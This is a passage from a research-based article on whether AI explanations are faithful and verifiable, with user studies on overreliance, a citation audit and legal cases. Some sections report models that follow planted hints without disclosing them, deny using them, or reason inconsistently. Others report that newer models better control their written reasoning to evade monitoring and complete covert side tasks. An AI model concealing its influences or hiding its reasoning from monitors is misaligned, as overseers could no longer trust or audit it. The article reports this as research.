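faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where n is the number of rationales whose answer followed the hint, c is the number of those that mention it, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor's opinion, one model scored almost 0.9 at k = 16. With a hint in the metadata, extra samples hardly helped.

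The argument is a sound criticism of the cue test, but it doesn't help a doctor who receives only one rationale. If 16 of 128 rationales mention the hint, a random sample of 16 has about a 90% chance of including at least one that mentions it, but a single randomly chosen rationale has a seven in eight chance of omitting it.

Reasoning can also affect the answer without revealing what influenced the model. Suppose a professor's opinion leads the model to write a one-sided argument for option B, and the argument then leads it to answer B. Deleting the argument would change the answer, so the argument would pass the three-dots test, but readers would not learn about the professor from it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns that training a model to do better on one measure of faithfulness may not improve its results on others.

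### Predicting how the model will behave

If a rationale describes how a model decides, it should help predict what the model does with a changed input. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had models make this prediction themselves. Ten open models labelled a text, such as a film review, edited it as little as possible to change their own label, and then labelled the edited version. Larger models succeeded in changing their label more often, with each doubling in size adding about 12 percentage points to the success rate.

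When the models were asked to state their reasons before editing, their edits were smaller and closer to the words people had marked as important, but fewer of them changed the label. The explanations therefore became more plausible but less faithful. Even an edit that does change the label is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because a model can simply replace "great" with "awful", and almost any classifier would call the result negative.

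Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanation helps somebody else predict its answers. Eighteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained their answers. Five other models then predicted the first model's answer about a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

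(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If accuracy rises from 75% to 81%, the score is 0.06 / 0.25 = 24%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones, that had given the same answer. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about it that other models lack.

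Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it swerved, contrary to that principle.

The study covered only questions with two possible answers, and the predictors were models, not doctors. But a reviewer can use the same method by changing a detail that the rationale implies is irrelevant and asking again. A reviewer can also reverse the question. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* describes models that answered yes to both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", giving a coherent argument each time, even though the prompts contained no planted cue.

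### Reasoning that the model needs

The tests with simple hints may understate how much a model's written reasoning reveals on hard tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, argues this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), which compares written reasoning to a scratchpad. A model doesn't need a scratchpad to use a hint such as "the answer is A", so it has little need to write about the hint. If a task takes several steps that the model can't do without writing, the model has to write those steps down in some form.

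METR tested this with maths problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts. The prompt included a clue to the answer, and some clues were puzzles that the models could not solve without written reasoning. In 21,272 runs with these puzzles, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps it took to solve it.

This result uses a relaxed standard. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2 and then adds 7. The rationale meets the standard because it shows the calculation, although the dream is false. When METR required the models to acknowledge the clue, they were not reliably faithful even with difficult clues. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and acknowledges that this could have made them mention the clues more often than usual.

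Even so, the reasoning was informative. Another model, which saw the problem, the reasoning and the answer but not the clue, detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. *LLM CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires reasoning*, a later replication, found a similar pattern. The newer models it tested often followed simple clues without disclosing them, but rarely did so with complex ones.

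A large model can probably recall that ibuprofen is risky with warfarin without working anything out, so its written reasoning may add little to the answer. Calculating a dose from a patient's weight, kidney function and other medicines takes several steps. The written reasoning is more likely to contain those steps, though they can still be wrong.

### What developers report about their newest models

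Developers' own reports from 2026 advise against relying on written reasoning alone. They mostly discuss monitorability, or how well someone can detect a model's behaviour from its reasoning. This differs from faithfulness, because incomplete reasoning may still reveal what a reviewer is looking for.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI calls the decrease "substantial" in the model's system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The evidence comes largely from tests in which the model was told to avoid detection, so it doesn't show how often ordinary rationales mislead. OpenAI still concludes that developers need other ways to audit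 models besides reading their reasoning.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is among the best the company has tested at controlling its written reasoning. Anthropic treats this and the model's skill at completing covert side tasks as "weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor".

Future models may do less of their reasoning in words. OpenAI's Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly before producing text. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) quotes several safety experts who worry less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until nobody can read a model's reasoning steps.

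### A checkable argument and a causal account

A rationale is an argument for the answer, and the doctor can check an argument without knowing where it came from. A proof is valid no matter how a mathematician found it. The medical rationale might contain these statements:

| Statement in the rationale | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The patient takes warfarin | Look in the patient's record |
| Ibuprofen makes serious bleeding more likely in patients on warfarin | Read the guideline |
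| The patient should therefore avoid ibuprofen | Decide whether this follows, and look for exceptions in the guideline |
| Paracetamol is a suitable alternative | Check the dose, the patient's liver function and other medicines |

The doctor should do this independently of the rationale's wording, since a fluent paragraph can persuade even when a step is wrong. The doctor should also check for omissions, because every statement in a rationale can be true while the most important fact, such as a recent stomach ulcer, is missing.

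The claim "The model advised against ibuprofen because the patient takes warfarin" describes what caused the answer, so pharmacology cannot confirm it. To test it, the reviewer has to change the prompt and run the model again. Asking the model is not a substitute. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier research in which models denied seeing hints that they had used to answer.

The cause of a model's output matters most when a sound argument could hide an unacceptable cause. Suppose a bank uses a language model to recommend which loan applications to refuse, and the model gives a woman's short credit history as its reason for refusing hers. Her history may well be short, and that may be a legitimate ground for refusal. But if the model approves the same application with a man's name on it, the stated reason does not explain why she was refused.

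## How explanations change the judgement of the people who use them

The doctor can check a rationale statement by statement, but people often accept an AI's output without checking it. A useful explanation helps people accept right outputs and reject wrong ones. Accepting a wrong output is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. Researchers usually measure overreliance as a rate, so a doctor who accepts 8 of 10 wrong outputs has an overreliance rate of 80%. A person and a model achieve complementary performance if they do better together than either does alone.

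Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that many experiments that seemed to favour explanations did not reach complementary performance, in which a person and a model together are more accurate than either alone. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51.1% of the time and the model 87.0%. People who saw the model's predictions with explanations were right 74.6% of the time, which was better than people alone but worse than the model alone.

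An explanation can produce such a gain just by making people agree more often. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right 87% of the time. People accept 60% of its answers, whether right or wrong, and an explanation raises both rates to 80%. The accuracy of their decisions rises by about 15 percentage points:

- without the explanation: 0.87 × 0.6 + 0.13 × 0.4 = 0.574
- with the explanation: 0.87 × 0.8 + 0.13 × 0.2 = 0.722

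People still can't tell right answers from wrong ones, and their overreliance has risen from 60% to 80%. If the model were right only half the time, the same explanation would leave their accuracy at 50%.

### Explanations that persuade

To avoid this problem, Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the model was about as accurate as people. Participants either judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive (the sentiment experiment that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed) or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants worked alone, some saw the model's recommendation and confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was highlighted words, and for the logic questions it was a short argument. Each group had about 100 people.

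Every group with AI help was more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not measurably improve accuracy further. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. Showing them the AI's recommendation and confidence raised this to 89%, and adding highlighted words gave 88%, which was not a statistically significant difference. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, but average accuracy does not show these opposite effects.

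The book reviews were an exception. When the model was wrong, people who saw highlighted words did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Most people could judge these reviews correctly by themselves, and they received feedback after each answer. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the model's mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

One possible remedy is to make people think before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In some designs, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In others, participants had to ask for the suggestion, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds.

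| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Designs that prompt thought first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

Prompting people to think reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points (d = 0.36). But it did not significantly change their accuracy across all meals, and people without any AI still did much better than they did on the meals the AI got wrong. A bank that makes its loan officers record a judgement before they see the model's score should therefore expect to reduce overreliance but not eliminate it.

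Buçinca and colleagues also found that the benefit depended on the person. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding mental work chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement 11% of the time with these designs, up from 2%. For other participants, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. The experiment had no group that saw the suggestion without an explanation, so it can't show how much of the overreliance the explanations caused.

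### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is partly a choice. People weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they gain from getting it right. In a simplified form, checking is worthwhile if

effort of checking < chance that the answer is wrong × gain from correcting it

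If the model is wrong 20% of the time and a correct answer earns 50 cents, checking its answer is worth up to 10 cents of effort. If a correct answer earns one cent, checking is worth up to a fifth of a cent. An explanation can make checking worthwhile by reducing the effort it takes.

In five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

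- Highlighting the path did not notably change overreliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest ones. The estimated reduction was 1.74 on the scale of the statistical model, with a 95% interval of 0.89 to 2.76. These units are not percentage points.
- Written directions such as "left, up, right" were harder to follow. People who had them overrelied more than people with highlighted paths, and about as much as people with no explanation.
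- In one version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. Overreliance fell to zero, although only 15 people used this version.
- People overrelied less when each correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

These results show that explanations can reduce overreliance, but the conditions were favourable because the researchers designed the paths so that every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. In credit scoring, by contrast, the SHAP values for a wrong score can look just as orderly as those for a right one.

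#### The verifiability argument

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue more generally that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. For example, a highlighted route through a large maze is quick to check, even though finding one is slow. Similarly, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source can confirm where Albert Einstein was born. But highlighted praise in a film review doesn't confirm that the review is positive, because the writer may go on to call the film terrible.

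Verification can make even a poor model useful. In one of their examples, a person who classifies 80% of images correctly works with a model that is right only 10% of the time. If its explanations always let her recognise when it is right, she can accept those answers and classify the other images herself. Her expected accuracy is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82

Fok and Weld compare 29 tasks from earlier studies. In five of them, explanations let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone (complementary performance). Three other tasks showed the same result, but in those the AI's recommendations and confidence were enough to produce it without explanations. The pattern is striking, but a prediction made before a new experiment would be stronger evidence, because Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification after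 the results had been published.

People can often verify only part of what an AI tells them. If a highlighted path goes through a wall, the explanation is wrong, but the suggested exit might still be right. For a credit score, the loan officer can verify that a debt belongs to the applicant, but not that the applicant will default. The doctor is in a better position, because he or she can check whether the guideline advises against ibuprofen with warfarin.

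Fok and Weld conclude that verifiability matters more than faithfulness for a single decision. That holds for the doctor, but not for a loan applicant who wants to contest the bank's reasons.

Fok and Weld also object to grading people by outcomes alone. Suppose two loan applications are identical, the model recommends approving both, and one borrower later defaults. Under the usual definition, an officer who approved both overrelied on the model once, although she could not have told the two cases apart. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether she could expect the model to do better than she would. This is the fairer standard for credit decisions. The usual definition works well for the medical answer, where pharmacists can establish what the right advice was.

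### Citations and trust

A citation lets people verify an answer only if they open it. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) describes a live experiment in which people received a commercial chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. The researchers recorded whether people checked the citations and asked how much they trusted the answers.

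People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. They trusted the answers less when they checked the citations. Checking may have lowered trust by exposing weak sources, but people chose whether to check, and those who already had doubts may have been more likely to do so.

The effect of random citations is a concern because real citations often do not support the statements they accompany. In the CITETRACE audit, about 31% did not. If doctors opened the links for 20% of answers and noticed 90% of the unsupported statements in those answers, they would catch only 18% of all unsupported statements, while the links may increase their trust in every answer.

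A hospital can check its logs to see how often doctors open links. If they rarely do, it could display the relevant guideline passage beside each statement. The maze experiments suggest this would help, because reading one sentence takes less effort than searching a long document. The hospital would still need to test the change, since a visible quotation could also make a wrong answer more persuasive.

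### Conclusions outside an explanation's scope

People can also read an explanation correctly but draw a conclusion it doesn't support. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied this with a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. They first interviewed nine people without training in machine learning. All nine could read the SHAP values, but four thought the values also showed what would happen if a feature changed. Seven assumed that the features in a counterfactual note were the most important ones for the original score.

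Giving the participants several explanations at once did not reliably correct these mistakes. Participants often kept to the explanation they found most intuitive and treated the others as confirmation.

The researchers then tested 316 people online. Each person saw either SHAP values or a curve showing how the score would change if one feature varied. The correct answer to six of the ten questions was "cannot tell from this explanation". One group had only the explanation and a short description of it. Two other groups first practised with a chatbot, which they could not use during the test. One group's chatbot explained why a question couldn't be answered from the explanation. The other group's chatbot did the same and also provided a second explanation that was enough to answer it.

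| Share of correct answers | Explanation only | Chatbot explained the limits | Chatbot also gave a second explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP: questions it could answer | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| SHAP: questions it could not answer | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curve: questions it could not answer | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

People who had used a chatbot also did better on the questions that can be answered using SHAP, so they were not simply choosing "cannot tell" more often. But they spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the others, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The study measured what people understood and did not test whether they made better decisions.

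The refused loan applicant could make the same mistake by reading the +0.09 for card balances as the effect of paying them off. Her letter could warn against this and add a counterfactual note, but participants in the experiment who had both kinds of help still missed more than a third of the limits.

### Why the experiments disagree

Task difficulty explains part of the conflict. Highlighted words saved little work on beer reviews, which took participants about 17 seconds each to judge, while a highlighted path saved a great deal of work in a large maze. But explanations do not help with every hard task. The logic questions took about a minute each, and explanations still misled people when the model was wrong. Checking a written argument can take as much thought as answering the question, and only 2% of the participants whose comments the researchers analysed for this task said they used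 the explanations to check the AI's answers.

Expertise matters because people need enough knowledge to recognise a mistake, such as an excessive dose that a pharmacist can spot but a patient may miss. Most participants in these experiments were online workers doing tasks that required no special training, so the results may not apply to doctors. Expertise also doesn't guarantee that explanations will help. The professional fraud analysts in Amarasinghe and colleagues' study gained no measurable benefit from them.

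Incentives also differed. Bansal and colleagues paid for every correct answer and added a bonus for beating the model. Buçinca and colleagues paid a fixed fee, with a $3 prize for the best performer in each batch. Vasconcelos and colleagues showed that a difference of 49 cents per answer can affect overreliance, but the risk of a serious bleed is a different kind of incentive. It gives a doctor more reason to check than an online worker has, but checking also keeps her other patients waiting.

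The models in these experiments were wrong between 16% and 35% of the time. If a medical system is wrong only 2% of the time, each check is less likely to find a mistake. If the cost-benefit argument is right, people will therefore check a more accurate model less often and accept a larger share of its mistakes, but none of these experiments tested this.

### How to test an explanation with its users

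Questionnaires are a poor substitute for such a test. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, cite an earlier review which found that user studies mainly ask about transparency, usefulness, usability, satisfaction and trust. High ratings on these do not show that people make better decisions:

- For beer reviews, 70% of people rated the AI's help useful when it came with explanations written by an expert and adapted to the model's confidence. Only 57% did when they saw just the confidence. Accuracy was not significantly better.
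- In the meal experiment, people who trusted the AI more were more likely to accept its wrong choice of ingredient, but not its right one.
- In the study by Xuan and colleagues, people who had learned the limits of SHAP values understood them better but rated them as less detailed.

Ratings of explanations are useful for finding out whether people will tolerate a design, but they can't show whether an explanation is sufficient, because a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer may also score well.

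The test must therefore include wrong outputs, and the reviewer should report separately how often people accept right and wrong outputs. The test needs doctors who see the medical system's answers with and without explanations, and also a group who work without the system, to show which mistakes people would have made anyway.

Measuring overreliance takes many decisions when wrong outputs are rare. To estimate an overreliance of around 50% to within 10 percentage points, the reviewer needs about 96 decisions on wrong outputs, and more if the doctors differ widely. If 5% of outputs are wrong, the reviewer needs about 1,920 decisions in total. Adding more wrong outputs saves time, but doctors who see many mistakes may become more watchful than they would be at work. Such a test is suitable for comparing two designs, but estimating overreliance in practice requires a longer trial with a realistic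 error rate.

The wrong answers should be ones the system actually produced, with their original explanations. An answer that allows ibuprofen and cites a real guideline for patients who don't take warfarin is a better test than one with a dead link. The reviewer should also include right answers with faulty explanations. If the advice to avoid ibuprofen comes with a link to a page about aspirin, the doctor should notice that the page doesn't support the advice, then look for a better source before rejecting it.

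## Why an explained output may be neither correct nor authoritative

An explanation can accurately describe how a model reached a wrong answer, so a doctor can check the explanation carefully, find nothing wrong with it, and still act on the wrong answer.

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) trained a small decision tree on German credit records. The tree has only three levels, so anyone can read the reason for a prediction directly from it. It classified one borrower as a bad risk because of the state of their checking account and because the loan ran for more than 31.5 months. That is exactly the rule the tree applied, but the records list this borrower as a good risk.

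A correct answer can also come with unfaithful citations. In Abbas and colleagues' experiment, a model dated *Smokey and the Bandit* correctly from memory but cited passages that contained a different year.

### The audit of Google's AI Overviews

*Does the Citation Matter?*, an October 2026 audit by Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, tested whether support and accuracy go together in AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's Gemini model writes above the search results. Between 16 and 18 September, the researchers sent Google 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic medical conversations. Doctors had written a rubric for each question, awarding points for what a good answer should contain and deducting them for mistakes. One rubric deducts eight points for telling a patient to take a double dose of warfarin after missing one.

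Google returned an overview for 96.4% of the questions. The overviews cited only 44.4% of the pages in the top five ordinary search results. They relied more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and less on the Cleveland Clinic and Britain's National Health Service. Their sources scored lower on four of six credibility criteria, though the differences were small.

The overviews contained 24,060 statements:

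| Type of statement | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A cited page supports it | 5,735 | 23.8% |
| No cited page supports it | 6,440 | 26.8% |
| Factual, but with no citation | 4,996 | 20.8% |
| Undecided, because a cited page was unreadable | 2,618 | 10.9% |
| Heading or conversational text | 4,271 | 17.8% |

Of the 12,175 statements in the first two rows, 47.1% had support. In one overview, Google told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the cited pages gave that advice.

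These verdicts came from HallOumi, an open classifier that is stricter than people. On a sample of 100 statements, it recognised 76.1% of those that human coders considered supported (its sensitivity) and 90.9% of those they considered unsupported (its specificity). Agnoli and colleagues used these figures to correct the result:

(observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.567

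Cited pages supported an estimated 56.7% of the statements (95% interval, 45.3% to 68.6%). CITETRACE's rate of full support, 61.2%, falls within this interval, although it came from different systems and questions.

The overviews earned 38.2% of the rubric points overall, including 54.2% of those for accuracy and 21.6% of those for completeness. Missing content accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points, so these scores don't mean that most of the answers were false. On a general check for factual errors, 93.4% of the overviews passed. But for 2,065 questions, the doctors had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions contained one. An example is advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The overviews did better on emergencies, directing people to care with appropriate urgency in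 94.9% of cases.

Accuracy and completeness had no measurable relationship with how well the citations supported the overviews (correlation 0.01). Overviews without citations earned 40.4% of the points for accuracy and completeness, and overviews with citations earned 39.2%. A reader could not have used the presence or quality of citations to pick out the better answers.

Agnoli and colleagues suggest several reasons but did not test any of them. The web pages may be out of date, Gemini may answer mostly from memory, or Google's system may write the answer first and look for matching citations afterwards.

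#### Limits of the graders and the benchmark

The lack of a relationship is not conclusive, because noise in the support rates could hide a modest one. HallOumi could judge only about four statements in each overview, so the support rate for a single overview is rough, and mistakes by the graders make it less accurate. Among short questions, the correlation was weak (0.06) but statistically significant.

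GPT-4.1 graded the overviews against the rubrics. On a standard measure, its agreement with doctors' grades was 0.707, compared with 0.681 between doctors. However, this comparison used only HealthBench's 34 general criteria. About 85% of the criteria in the audit were specific to one question, and the audit's coders had no clinical training, so they could not check them. The correction for HallOumi also has a narrow basis. Two coders split the sample of 100 between them, so the audit doesn't show how often people would disagree about support.

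HealthBench questions are also unlike ordinary searches, averaging 44 words and sometimes combining several turns of a conversation. Support and accuracy were much the same for the 1,714 single-turn questions of 44 words or fewer, so length doesn't explain the results. But the doctors wrote the rubrics for chatbot replies, which tend to be longer than overviews, so Google's completeness score is probably lower than it should be. The audit also covers just three days of a product that Google keeps changing.

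### What it takes to overturn a decision

If an explanation doesn't show that an output is correct, it may still show that one is wrong. In their May 2026 paper, Freiesleben and colleagues ask when the evidence is strong enough for a bank to reverse a refusal by its own standards. They distinguish three decisions:

- The ideal decision depends on whether the applicant will in fact repay, which nobody knows yet.
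- The justified decision is to approve her if p(x) > τ, where x is her true data, p(x) is the true probability that someone with that data repays, and τ is the bank's cut-off.
- The actual decision is to approve her if p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ is the data on file.

The actual decision can differ from the justified one because the model is wrong, because the file is wrong, or both.

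Explanations sometimes reveal behaviour that seems mistaken. A larger tree trained on the same German records refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 marks, but would have approved a request for 1,382. Asking for more money should not improve an applicant's chances, and two applications this similar should surely get the same answer. At least one decision is therefore wrong, but it might be the approval rather than the refusal.

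These figures, adapted from one of the paper's counterexamples, show how. The bank approves anyone whose chance of repayment exceeds 50%.

| | True chance of repayment | Model's estimate | Actual decision | Justified decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 20% | 40% | Refuse | Refuse |
| Her counterfactual | 26% | 52% | Approve | Refuse |

The counterfactual has exposed a real mistake, but correcting it would not get the applicant her loan.

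Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for LIME and for Anchors, which produces short if-then rules. A LIME weight with the wrong sign can show that some of the model's estimates are wrong for similar applicants, but these errors don't necessarily change any decision. If the true chance of repayment is 60% and the model's estimate is 80%, the bank should approve the loan either way. An Anchors rule that conflicts with a sound human rule can show that the model decides wrongly about a similar applicant, though not necessarily about the applicant in question.

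These results all assume that the person's intuition is right, but it may be wrong. For example, a very high income can accompany irregular self-employment and a lower chance of repayment. An odd explanation is still a good reason to open a review, which is the lower standard Huang and Grote set for contesting a decision. To overturn the decision, Freiesleben and colleagues look for other evidence.

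#### Predictive multiplicity

Predictive multiplicity means that equally good models disagree about the same person. Suppose the bank trains ten models on the same data, in the same way except for choices such as the random seed. Seven refuse the applicant and three approve her. If the justified decision is to refuse, three models are wrong, and if it is to approve, seven are. Either way, at least 30% of the models are wrong about her:

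chance that a randomly chosen model is wrong ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse) = min(0.3, 0.7) = 0.3

The calculation assumes that her file is accurate and that the bank has no good reason to prefer the model it used.

Disagreement from a minority of the bank's ten models seems too weak to reverse a refusal by itself, since the bank can reply that most of them agree with it, but it is a good reason for a loan officer to look at the case. Even if all ten models agreed, the refusal could still be wrong, because the bank trained them on the same records and they may share the same mistake.

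#### Incorrect feature values

The applicant whose file contains somebody else's debt has a stronger case. She needs to prove that the debt isn't hers and that removing it changes the decision. If her default score falls from 0.23 to 0.12, below the bank's cut-off of 0.15, the bank should approve the loan. If it falls only to 0.18, the refusal stands even though the file was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want applicants to have a way to run the model on corrected data. Their argument assumes that the model's prediction from the corrected data is right, but a bank that denied this would cast doubt on its own model.

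#### Neglected overruling evidence

A decision can follow from accurate data and still leave out something important. Software that examines only a student's submitted answers may flag her for cheating even though she wrote them herself. Her drafts, handwritten notes or version history could show that she did, but the software cannot use them.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, with ideal models, using more evidence never increases the average number of wrong decisions. In practice, people will submit only the evidence that helps them. The bank's model also can't score a document that it has no field for, so a person has to judge what the document is worth. This evidence is therefore the hardest to handle at scale, but it can correct mistakes that work on the model would never reveal.

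Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all three kinds of evidence. But their framework holds the bank to its own standards and does not settle whether those standards are acceptable or who may set them.

### Who decides, and under which text

An output is authoritative if a person or body entitled to decide the matter has adopted it, or if it reproduces the text that governs the matter. Accuracy doesn't make it authoritative. Even if software predicted a judge's rulings perfectly, nobody would have to pay damages until the judge ruled.

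For the advice on ibuprofen, a reviewer would ask:

- Who is entitled to decide? The doctor can prescribe, but the language model can't.
- Which text governs? The hospital's prescribing policy may be stricter than the guideline the model cites.
- Which version is current? The model may quote last year's guideline accurately.
- Who answers for the output? If the advice harms a patient, the responsibility could fall on the doctor, the hospital or the software company.

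*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) points out that feature attributions don't show whether a prediction respects the rules that apply to it. The paper proposes that experts or legal authorities write those rules into a probabilistic model that checks the language model's output. The design is untested and has unsolved technical problems. Even if it worked, an institution would still have to decide who may write the rules and who may revise them.

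#### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims decision by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, describes a chatbot answer that contradicted the company's policy. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had "already travelled" could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to an Air Canada page stating that the policy did not cover requests made after travel.

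The link led to an official page on the right subject, but the page contradicted the chatbot's answer. Moffatt relied on the answer, bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduction within days. Air Canada refused to pay, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the company responsible for everything on its website. He saw no reason for customers to trust one part of the site more than another, or to check one against the other. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so it owed Moffatt compensation for negligent misrepresentation.

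The chatbot's answer was not itself the rule on bereavement fares. Air Canada said that its tariff, which sets out its terms for passengers, protected it from the claim, but it never produced the relevant part. The tribunal therefore could not compare the chatbot's answer or the web page with the governing text.

The decision also shows that an authoritative output can be incorrect. The tribunal awarded the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the reduced fares would have cost, but two of its totals don't match its own figures:

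| | Figures in the decision (Canadian dollars) | Correct result | Tribunal's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid for both flights | 794.98 + 845.38 | 1,640.36 | 1,630.36 |
| Outward flight at the reduced fare | 380 + 62.12 + 22.11 | 464.23 | 474.23 |
| Return flight at the reduced fare | 380 + 67.12 + 58.13 | 505.25 | 505.25 |
| Damages | Amount paid − both reduced fares | 670.88 | 650.88 |

The order was for $650.88, plus interest and fees. Moffatt should have received $20 more, but could enforce only the sum in the order.

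Business Law Today notes that this was not a court decision. It also concerned a customer on a company's own website, and a court might expect more checking from a doctor, who has the training to read the guideline.

### US rules on machine-generated evidence

Suppose a lawyer asks a language model whether an AI output must pass a reliability test before a US federal court can admit it as evidence. The model could answer yes and quote Rule 707 word for word from an official document. The answer would be misleading even though the quotation was accurate, because Rule 707 is only a proposal.

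Rule 702 requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. It covers an expert who uses AI to reach a conclusion, but it doesn't clearly cover AI output that a party offers without an expert, for example through an employee who ran a face-recognition search but doesn't know how the system works. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes for the federal courts, proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. It would apply the same test to AI output offered without an expert.

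The draft went out for public comment in August 2025. It drew more than 70 written comments and testimony at two hearings, according to the committee's *Meeting Agenda* (2026). Most commentators thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Some wanted to require an expert in every case, while others would have accepted unbiased validation tests instead. The National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* also reports a concern that the cost of experts would favour richer parties.

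On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to recommend the rule for now. Its revised draft covers evidence generated by "artificial intelligence" and requires a party to give notice before using it. The party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output, but in exceptional circumstances the court could rely on other proof. A court might therefore accept an unexplained output if there were strong evidence that it was reliable, but an explanation that did not show reliability would not be enough.

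The revised rule may never take effect. Overley's *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (2026) reports that the committee is studying a survey of nearly 1,000 judges and organising a symposium. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put any version of the rule more than three years away. An undated Law360 report, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The committee has not published its separate proposal on deepfakes for comment either, according to Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause*.

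For now, a party that offers AI output without an expert usually has to show only that the output is relevant and authentic, according to the National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026). Authentic means that the output is what the party claims it is. A printout can be authentic because the named software produced it, and still be wrong. If the court admits it, the judge or jury still decides whether to believe it.

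### Separate evidence for correctness and for authority

A reviewer needs evidence from outside the explanation on both points. For the two examples, it might look like this:

| Purpose | Evidence | Credit score | Medical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Outcomes | How many borrowers with similar scores defaulted | How many patients bled after doctors followed similar advice |
| Correctness | Independent measurement | The lender's own record of whose debt it is | A test of how quickly the patient's blood clots |
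| Correctness | Expert adjudication | An underwriter assesses the file without seeing the score | Two pharmacists judge the advice |
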